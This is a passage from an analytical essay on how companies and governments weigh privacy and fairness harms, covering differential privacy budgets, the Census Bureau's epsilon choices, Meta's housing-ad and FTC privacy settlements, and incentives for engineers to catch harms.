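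VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia, probably because a method that prevents a model from relying on any one document also makes it hard to learn a fact that appears in only a few. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap when models wrote about a topic at length. On scientific topics, VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy was 39.5 percent, compared with 50.4 for Gemma 3 and 39.1 for GPT-2.

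More computing power improves a privately trained model only up to a limit. McKenna and colleagues trained models of up to 778 million parameters with different amounts of noise, and used the results to predict the best way to train under a given privacy budget. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, they found little benefit in going beyond about 10^20 arithmetic operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. A developer who wanted a better model would need more people's data or a larger epsilon.

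The best private model is also much smaller than an ordinary model trained with the same computing power. With 10^22 operations, it has about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. To train a billion-parameter model optimally, a developer might need data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10^23 operations. McKenna and colleagues contrast this with an earlier estimate that, without privacy protection, a developer could train a 20-billion-parameter model on about two billion examples.

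These results come from models that fill in missing words, an older design than today's chatbots. But the same approach predicted VaultGemma's loss to within 1 percent. A company can therefore estimate fairly well how much a stricter epsilon would worsen its model's performance. No comparable method exists for estimating how much the people in the data would benefit.

### How the Census Bureau chose its budget

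The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed population counts while keeping each person's answers confidential. For the 2020 census, it protected the counts with differential privacy. A committee of senior career executives set the numerical limit on privacy loss, according to the Bureau's *New DAS Phase*.

In April 2021 the Census Bureau released trial data with an epsilon of 12.2. That June it announced a final epsilon of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing (Census Bureau, 2021). This raised e^ε, the factor in the formula, from about 200,000 to about 330 million.

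The increase was a response to complaints about accuracy, not to a new discovery about privacy. Users of the trial data had complained about errors in the counts for tribal areas, towns and racial groups, so the committee allowed less noise. All five kinds of feedback listed in the Bureau's announcement concerned accuracy. This is understandable, because a city planner can find an error by comparing two tables, while a resident can't see how much privacy they lose when a table is published. The committee still refused requests for nearly perfect counts of individual city blocks, because such counts would have defeated the protection.

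Abowd and Schmutte had proposed a more systematic way to choose the limit. An agency would relax it until the benefit of slightly more accurate statistics no longer outweighed the harm of slightly more privacy loss. They noted that the mathematics of differential privacy shows only which combinations of privacy and accuracy are possible. To choose among them, an agency also needs to know how much people value each, and they concluded that economists needed a much better understanding of those values.

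A market would not reveal it either. Other economists have modeled markets in which an analyst pays people for the use of their data. But answering a census is compulsory, and everyone in it gets the same epsilon, so nobody can buy extra protection. Accurate statistics also benefit many people who would never take part in the sale.

### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce prohibited the Census Bureau, which it oversees, from adding noise to anything the Bureau publishes. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells the Bureau to publish less detailed figures instead, for example by rounding them or combining small areas, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticized the department for overriding its statisticians and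 for putting the order into effect immediately, without public comment.

The government argues that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. This concern is reasonable, since people may distrust a count that an agency has deliberately changed. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups. The 2020 results will stay as they are, and the Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

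Critics reply that rounding can produce larger errors than noise. If the Bureau rounds a village's population of 149 to the nearest hundred, it publishes 100, an error of 49. Noise with an epsilon of 0.1 would change that single count by 10 on average. The Association of Public Data Users warned in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that the order would leave people with less privacy, less usable data, or both. It said even county figures may be hard to publish in Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. It also said that even some critics of the 2020 method were worried about the order.

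Census officials conceded at a conference in August that the ban would prevent the Bureau from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reported that the Bureau was not discontinuing any data products. Both can be true if the Bureau keeps publishing the same products with less data in them. The dispute was still going on in October, when *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) listed privacy protection among the changes proposed for the census.

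Rounding also removes the measure of privacy loss. Suppose the village rounds its HIV count to the nearest ten. It publishes 10 if there are 14 cases and 20 if there are 15, so a neighbor who knows about the other 14 can still tell whether the newcomer is the fifteenth. One person's data changes the chance of publishing 20 from zero to one, which is impossible under any finite epsilon unless δ is 1. Rounding may still be adequate if nobody has such detailed knowledge, but the Bureau can no longer add up the losses from its tables and compare the total with a limit.

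### Harms that epsilon does not measure

Epsilon limits what outsiders can learn from the inclusion of one person's data, but not what they can learn about groups. During the Second World War, the army used small-area data from the Census Bureau to intern Japanese Americans. Differential privacy would have done little to prevent this, since adding or removing one person hardly changes the number of Japanese Americans in a district. It also wouldn't stop an insurer from learning that people in a certain neighborhood make more claims and charging all of them more.

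An epsilon for published results also does not cover the raw data. Thousands of Amazon employees could listen to Alexa recordings without a business need, and adding noise to Amazon's models would not have changed their access. McKenna and colleagues warn that a company training on user data may need additional protections.

Epsilon does not reflect how sensitive the data is. An epsilon of 2 limits the change in the odds equally for a favorite song and a diagnosis, although revealing the diagnosis could lead to someone losing their job. A company would have to set a stricter limit for diagnoses, and setting it requires the contextual knowledge that Gogoll says engineers often lack.

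Finally, the noise added to protect privacy can harm small groups. A population count that is off by 10 people makes little difference to a city but could cost a tribal area of 50 people part of its funding. Private training may also make a model worse for speakers of a rare dialect, because it limits the influence of each unusual example.

### The shadow price of a fairness limit

A company can also cap the difference between groups. Suppose a bank uses a model to block fraudulent card payments, and the model wrongly blocks more payments by members of one ethnic group. The bank wants to lose as little money as possible while keeping the gap below a limit. In symbols, it has to

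minimize L(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ c,

where θ stands for the model's settings, L is the bank's loss, g is the gap and c is the cap. The standard method is to minimize a combined expression,

L(θ) + λ × (g(θ) − c).

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the shadow price of the cap. At the best solution, it equals the bank's extra loss per unit of tightening, for small changes in the cap.

Without a cap, suppose the model wrongly blocks 10 more payments per 1,000 for the minority group, and the bank loses 500,000 dollars a year. To reduce the gap to x, it has to accept a loss of at least

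500 + 2 × (10 − x)² thousand dollars.

| Cap on the gap, per 1,000 payments | Bank's annual loss | Shadow price, per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $0 |
| 8 | $508,000 | $8,000 |
| 6 | $532,000 | $16,000 |
| 4 | $572,000 | $24,000 |
| 2 | $628,000 | $32,000 |

Management could charge the fraud team the shadow price, 16,000 dollars a year per unit of gap. The team would then minimize its own costs by reducing the gap to exactly 6. The charge would work much like a transfer price, but management could calculate it only after deciding that a gap of 6 was acceptable.

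A shadow price can be useful in an argument about fairness because a manager who objects that a limit is too expensive would have to say whether 8,000 dollars is too much for the first steps. The manager may decide that it is not.

But the shadow price measures the cost to the bank, not the harm to its customers. Suppose a second bank has better data and can reduce its gap for a quarter of the cost. At the same cap of 6, its shadow price is 4,000 dollars instead of 16,000, although customers of both banks face the same number of wrongly blocked payments. If more of those payments were for urgent medicine, the harm would grow but neither shadow price would change. With no cap, the shadow price is zero, even though the gap is at its widest.

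### Meta's limit on skewed housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook selects an audience, and Meta's algorithms decide which members of that audience see the ad, so an advertiser can choose a racially balanced audience and still reach mostly white people. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its system for housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. The two sides announced a settlement the same day.

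Meta paid a penalty of 115,054 dollars, the most the law allowed at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* A sum that small would hardly have changed how a company of Meta's size runs its advertising. The other terms were more demanding. For housing ads, Meta had to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and it had to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

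This system compares the people who could have seen a housing ad (the eligible audience) with the people who did see it. IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit* quotes the Justice Department as saying the system would substantially reduce differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the two groups. The table shows an invented example of this comparison.

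| Group | Eligible audience | People who saw the ad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Black | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 13% | −2 points |
| Asian | 5% | 5% | 0 |

One way to summarize the skew is to add up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

(10 + 8 + 2 + 0) / 2 = 10 percent.

This is the share of the ad's viewers who would have to be replaced with other people for the two columns to match. The company could then change how it distributes the ad until this share fell below a limit.

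In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on numerical targets for the system, and the Justice Department announced that a court would oversee Meta's compliance until June 27, 2026. Marketing Dive reported that the two sides had chosen an outside firm, Guidehouse, to review the results, and that the court would settle any disputes. The arrangement therefore met one condition for an internal price, which is that someone outside the responsible team checks the measurement. It also gave Meta a reason to act on the result.

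A target of this kind can still allow harm. If it required nine in ten ads to have a skew of no more than 10 percent, 100 out of 1,000 ads could be skewed by any amount. A skewed ad for a rare subsidized apartment would also count the same as one for a luxury condominium.

A company could also meet the target without helping anyone. If the eligible audience is half women, but 620 men and 380 women see an ad, the company can remove the skew by withholding the ad from 240 of the men, without showing it to any more women. The target should therefore include a count of the people in each group who see the ads.

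The comparison also depends on which users are eligible to see the ad. If an advertiser could exclude Black users from the eligible audience, a system that showed the ad to a perfectly matching group would exclude them too. To prevent this, the settlement forbids Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics. Errors in estimating race could also make an unbalanced audience appear balanced, for example if the system often misclassifies Black users.

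### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Meta's targets measured a difference in outcomes, regardless of the company's intentions. By the time court oversight was due to end, the federal government had turned against judging discrimination this way. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. According to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), the order directs agencies to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible, on the principle that equal treatment guarantees "equality of opportunity, not outcomes".

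In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department did the same in July and will now treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

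Lenders face less federal pressure too. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, has also narrowed its rules against credit discrimination. In October, Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organizations were challenging the change in court. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such lawsuit.

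In January, the federal housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules, arguing that courts, not an agency, should interpret the law on this point. The proposal was not yet final in late April, when Lehman (2026) wrote in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that adopting it would leave courts to decide claims without guidance from the agency's rules.

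Despite these changes, people can still sue over disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* notes, and an agency can't overrule that decision. The repeal matters more for organizations that receive federal money, because the Court held in 2001 that private individuals can't sue them for disparate impact under the main law on race discrimination in federally funded programs.

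Private lawsuits are also limited because victims often cannot see the harm, as was the case for Alexa users. Someone who never saw an ad for an apartment has no reason to suspect discrimination. To discover it, they would need figures like those Meta had to produce under the settlement.

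## Reviews, checklists and incentives for engineers

Most technical decisions don't produce a figure like the ones the government required for Meta's housing ads. To catch harm in these decisions, a company has to get people to look for it, for example by reviewing products before launch or rewarding those who find problems. Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports that the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. The review program took its present form after a settlement with the FTC.

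### The order behind Meta's privacy review

Facebook, now Meta, had been under an FTC privacy order since 2012. In 2018 the FTC opened an investigation after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The government alleged that Facebook had broken the order, in part by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. In *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020), Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, confirmed that the company had agreed to pay $5 billion and change how it handled privacy.

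The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. If a product presents a material risk, for example because it collects health data or is meant for children, the company has to write a fuller report. The report must describe what data the product collects, how long the company will keep it, what could go wrong and which safeguards apply. It must also list any other safeguards the company knew about but did not adopt, and explain why.

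That last item makes it harder to drop a concern without a record. The drafters of the Robodebt proposal could leave out a legal warning without explaining why. A manager at Meta who rejects a shorter retention period must give a written reason, and the reports go every quarter to Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive, and to an outside assessor. The assessor examines the program every two years for 20 years and may not rely mainly on management's assurances. Meta cannot remove the assessor unless a majority of a committee of independent directors votes to do so.

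The required review covers the privacy, confidentiality and integrity of data. A team that handled its data properly could pass even if its model worked badly for speakers of African American English.

The order also gives the company up to 120 days to delete material that a user has removed, except in backups or where deletion is technically infeasible. Gogoll's 72-hour cache would easily meet this deadline. An engineer can check a deadline without knowing anything about users' lives, which makes it a good rule for most cases. But an engineer who has met it has no reason to ask whether some users need faster deletion.

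### The dispute over gaps in the program

In 2021 the assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, reported "gaps and weaknesses" in the new program. Insurance Journal (2023) quotes Protiviti's conclusion that "substantial additional work is required". The FTC cited these findings in 2023 when it accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order. The agency proposed stricter terms, including a ban on making money from minors' data.

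Meta (2024) replied that the assessment covered only the program's first six months, and that under the order the assessor was expected to find gaps. The assessor had also found that the foundations of an effective program were in place. Meta also argued that the FTC had not connected any of the gaps to actual harm to users.

The first two points are fair, since a new program of this size will have faults. The lack of known harm is weaker evidence, because an assessor who tests procedures learns how many have gaps but not how many people those gaps have hurt.

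Meta and the FTC are still arguing about who can change the order. Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) reported that an appeals court had allowed a federal district court to consider Meta's challenge. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026) reported that the government asked that court in April to let the FTC proceed. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement.

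### From human reviewers to instant decisions

Until 2025, human reviewers at Meta carried out almost all of its risk assessments, and a product could not launch without their approval. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported on internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team has to meet. The team then verifies that it has met them. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the team asks them to.

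At 1,800 reviews a month, automating 90 percent would leave 180 for people, or about nine per working day instead of 90. If Meta kept enough reviewers, they could then spend much more time on each difficult case. But according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*, Meta later cut some jobs in its risk organization because technology was handling more of the routine work.

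Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit those that no person had reviewed. The documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions in sensitive areas, including risks to young people. Decisions about users in the European Union were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people checked it. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025), Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji of the privacy group EPIC argued that AI was unsuited to the task.

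The questionnaire may be a bigger weakness than the AI. An engineer who thinks of census figures as routine data enrichment will probably describe them that way on a form, and the AI will assess an inaccurate description. A human reviewer might make the same mistake, but could ask an unexpected question.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta says privacy is a core component of how it evaluates its engineering teams. Both statements may be true, since Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that a team will give more attention to launch dates than to privacy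 if it can measure launch dates precisely and privacy work only roughly.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) describes a broader program that covers safety and security as well as privacy. AI now fills in documents and scans product proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing. It usually does the first review, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious cases. Protti calls the results dramatically better, but does not say how many problems the system catches or misses, or whether experts check every decision or only a sample.

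### Why known problems go unfixed

Krieger's complaint about incentives resembles what researchers heard at other companies between 2019 and 2024, before reviews like Meta's became largely automatic. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed another 267. Teams often discovered unfair results only after customers complained or journalists wrote about them, and many lacked the demographic data to check for them.

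Michael Madaio and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. Until then, fairness work had depended largely on individuals who cared about it and pressed their colleagues. The practitioners worried that people would tick the boxes without thinking. But if the company had adopted the checklist, someone who wanted to delay a launch could point to an official step that the team had skipped. This could give their concern more weight, even if the checklist contained nothing new to an experienced engineer.

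In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners. Many of the practitioners' organizations acted mainly under outside pressure, and performance reviews often gave little weight to ethics work. David Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought the questions in ethics guidelines were not theirs to answer. An engineer who builds a general-purpose component may not know how customers will use it, and the customers' own engineers may be unable to change it.

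These studies are good evidence that people who recognize a problem often cannot get it fixed, but much weaker evidence about how many people fail to recognize one. Someone who has never thought of a cache as a privacy risk will not mention it in an interview, and people who agree to discuss fairness probably notice more problems than their colleagues. The interviews may therefore make the interpretive deficit look less common than it is.

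### Arguments that win resources

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had persuaded companies to put more money and staff into responsible AI. They interviewed 16 people, ten of them scientists or engineers, from 13 companies between July and September 2023. Companies rarely opposed the work but often neglected it when it competed with other goals.

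Every participant mentioned fear of bad publicity. Six found it useful to keep a list of other companies' public failures, and one called this the most effective argument. Good publicity was a much weaker motive. Customers mattered more in some industries than others. A bank employee said people would trust a bank less if it damaged its brand, and someone at a small hiring company said the company would make no profit unless underserved communities trusted it.

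Another participant explained that companies fear even weak lawsuits because plaintiffs may obtain embarrassing internal documents. The second Robodebt settlement shows how much such documents can cost a defendant.

A scandal at a competitor works a little like a price. Managers learn from it that a kind of decision has become dangerous, and they can respond without understanding the technical cause. But it reflects how much attention a harm attracted, and a chatbot that insults someone may attract more than a filter that quietly drops thousands of records. Fear of publicity can also lead companies to do less about harms. One participant's company avoided any visible work on responsible AI because critics might find fault with it.

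The growth of generative AI after 2022 made more managers aware of the risks, but one participant thought ethics work had gained less momentum than the business. The most established topics benefited most. Another participant found it easy to get support for privacy assessments and bias tests, but harder to get it for work on AI's effects on jobs.

When companies did weigh ethics against other goals, they seldom used money. Wang and colleagues recorded the observation that trade-offs are never "explicit numbers of value", but things like how long a team can work on a problem. Engineers' time therefore acts as a shadow price for ethics. If checking a filter delays a launch by two weeks, a manager can see the delay in the schedule, but not the benefit to the people whose text the filter removes.

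### Experiments with documentation and incentives

Interviews cannot show whether a document or a bonus changes what engineers build. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd tested documentation by giving about two dozen engineers a machine-learning task with problematic data and asking them to think aloud. Some also received a datasheet, which describes how the data was collected, whom it covers and what it is suitable for. These engineers mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

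This is direct evidence that a document that takes little work to produce can reduce the interpretive deficit. The engineers could learn from the datasheet that a group was missing, for example, instead of having to work it out from the data alone. But the sample was small, and people who know a researcher is listening may read more carefully than they would before a deadline. The study also depended on someone having written an accurate datasheet. The makers of C4, for example, could not have warned anyone about dialects until they had measured what their word list removed.

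A much larger experiment tested the finished algorithms. For *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Bo Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the training data, the engineers' incentives, and whether the engineers received a reminder about bias or technical advice on avoiding it. They compared the algorithms' 8.2 million predictions with the real test results of 20,000 people.

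In the experiment, biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Better data helped partly by giving the algorithms better examples to learn from, but about a third of the benefit arose because the engineers who received it worked harder and responded more to incentives. A plausible reason is that effort makes more difference when the data allow a good result. There was no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code, so a company can't expect to solve the problem just by hiring different programmers.

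The result gives some support to Gogoll's advice to make several repairs at once, because incentives and information worked better together than either would have alone. It also suggests that the interview studies' focus on motivation is incomplete, since a motivated engineer with skewed data will often still produce a skewed model. However, Cowgill and colleagues had the correct answer for every person, so they could measure bias precisely. An employer doesn't have that answer for the applicants it rejects.

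### Twitter's bounty for bias

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security faults. Meta says it has awarded more than $25 million to over 1,400 researchers, an average of about $18,000 each. In the summer of 2021, Twitter tried the same approach to finding bias. It published the code of an algorithm that chose which part of a picture to show in a preview, and offered a first prize of $3,500 for evidence of harm.

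The winner, graduate student Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces and found that the algorithm favored those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair or in wheelchairs and favored English text over Arabic. Twitter's own staff had tested for differences by race and sex. The contest brought in people who thought to check other things, which a company needs when knowledge is dispersed.

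Twitter scored the entries by the type of harm, its severity and the number of people affected. This gave each harm a single figure, which is about as close to a price as any company has come. But experts had to assign the points by judgment, and a product manager who received only the total would have lost nothing by ignoring it.

Outsiders can find problems only in what they can test. They could feed pictures to the cropping algorithm, but they could not have discovered a cache inside Twitter's servers. The contest is also weak evidence of whether a company would act on the reports, because Twitter had already decided to stop most automatic cropping. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it dismissed most of the team that had organized the contest.

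### Betting on internal problems

A prediction market would let employees report what they know without having to persuade a manager. Suppose a company issues a contract that pays one dollar if an audit finds user records past their deletion date by the end of the year. It trades at 20 cents, which implies a chance of about 20 percent. A developer who knows about the 72-hour cache thinks the chance is 90 percent, and buys 100 contracts for 20 dollars. The expected profit is

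100 × 0.90 − 20 = 70 dollars.

Purchases like this push up the price. A manager who sees it rise from 20 to 60 cents learns that something is probably wrong with deletion, without knowing who thinks so or why. If trading is anonymous, the manager can't discount the warning because of the developer's job title. This would be a price-like signal in the full sense.

Such markets can work inside companies. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets forecast outcomes such as car sales and project deadlines, with squared errors up to 25 percent lower than those of expert forecasts. They performed well despite having few traders and small rewards, and became more accurate as traders gained experience. Their main fault was that Google's employees were too optimistic about their own company, which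 would be a serious weakness in a market about its misconduct.

Ethical risk is also harder to bet on than car sales. Ford counts the cars it sells whether or not anyone bets on the number, but a contract about deletion pays only if somebody looks for the old records, so a developer who is right about the cache can still lose money. The price reflects the chance that the company will discover a problem, which may be low even if the problem certainly exists. Someone also has to think of the question first, and nobody at the insurer would have written a contract about geocoding unless they already suspected it was a problem.

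The market could also create bad incentives. A developer who has bet that an audit will find old records gains by leaving them there. A price of 60 cents would be evidence in a lawsuit that management had reason to suspect a violation. Given the fear of internal documents that Wang and colleagues found, many lawyers would probably advise against opening the market. A company might use such a market for a narrow question it already intends to audit, but not to discover unknown harms.

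### Gogoll's translation layer

Gogoll proposes a more deliberate exchange of knowledge, which he calls a translation layer. To identify what is at stake, people who know the users first tell developers about them, and developers explain how the system behaves. The exchange is also meant to give developers new categories, so that someone who finds a geographic feature useful learns to ask whether it stands in for race. The team then deliberates, and must hear developers' ethical judgments as well as their technical ones. Finally, the team turns its conclusions into specifications, tests and limits in the code.

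Meta's program contains some of these elements. Meta says it has written hundreds of reusable requirements and built rules into its infrastructure to restrict data to permitted purposes. An engineer whose code breaks such a rule does not need to know why the rule exists. This works well for questions the company has already answered, but less well for new ones.

Gogoll distinguishes concerns that come with a technology from those that depend on its use. Any classifier may make more mistakes for one group than another, so a company can teach all its engineers to test for this. Which mistakes matter most depends on how the classifier is used, and an engineer may need a doctor to explain that missing a tumor is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Talking to people who know the setting could also reveal ways to improve a system. For example, a team might learn that many job seekers took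 time off to care for children, and stop its ranking system from penalizing career gaps.

Gogoll thinks agile software development already does part of this. Agile teams work in short cycles, often two weeks long, and meet regularly to plan and review their work. They have little hierarchy, so a developer's concern may get a better hearing. But a meeting does not help if everyone still describes the cache as a question of speed. The product owner, who represents the users' and the company's interests in the team, knows the context but not most of the code. If only the product owner connects the code to its context, a detail that a developer doesn't report never reaches anyone who could interpret it. Short cycles also focus attention on what the team can finish next, so he suggests regular interruptions in which the team returns to basic questions about whom the software affects.

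The proposal deals well with scattered facts and narrow categories, and it is easier to try than an internal price. Gogoll leaves its form to each organization, which is sensible but makes the proposal hard to test. He offers no evidence that teams with a translation layer build less harmful software. The proposal's main weakness is that it gives managers no reason to act on what they hear. The insurer's managers could listen to the engineer and still keep the census figures. The written reasons and outside assessor in the FTC's order would make that decision more uncomfortable.

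### AI tools that read the whole code base

No human reviewer can read all of a large company's code, but an AI system can read much of it and compare it with the privacy policy, the contracts and the engineers' messages. It could notice that a cache keeps data for 72 hours although the company promises immediate deletion, even if no employee knows both facts. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can capture some of the local knowledge that Hayek thought a central planner could never obtain.

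This would weaken Gogoll's first obstacle considerably. Each of his four developers knows something that is visible in code, and an AI tool does not depend on them to decide what is worth reporting. It would help less with facts that nobody has written down, such as how nurses actually use a screen. Someone would also still have to run a filter on suitable text and compare the results to learn how often it removes text in a dialect, because the code does not show this.

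A tool that finds more problems may also produce too many warnings. Suppose engineers make 10,000 changes a month, of which 20 create a real privacy problem. A tool that catches 90 percent of the real problems and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless changes produces

0.90 × 20 + 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 18 + 200 = 218 warnings.

Only about one in twelve of the tool's warnings is real. Engineers who have dismissed eleven false alarms may well dismiss the next warning too, and the tool would then have the same credibility problem that Gogoll describes for developers.

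There is not yet enough evidence to settle this. A company could plant known faults in a copy of its code, compare how many the AI and its human reviewers find, and then record how many of the real warnings led to a change. Meta has not reported such a test in its public account of its program. Recording the changes matters as much as counting the faults found, because Amazon found its location fault twice before it acted effectively.
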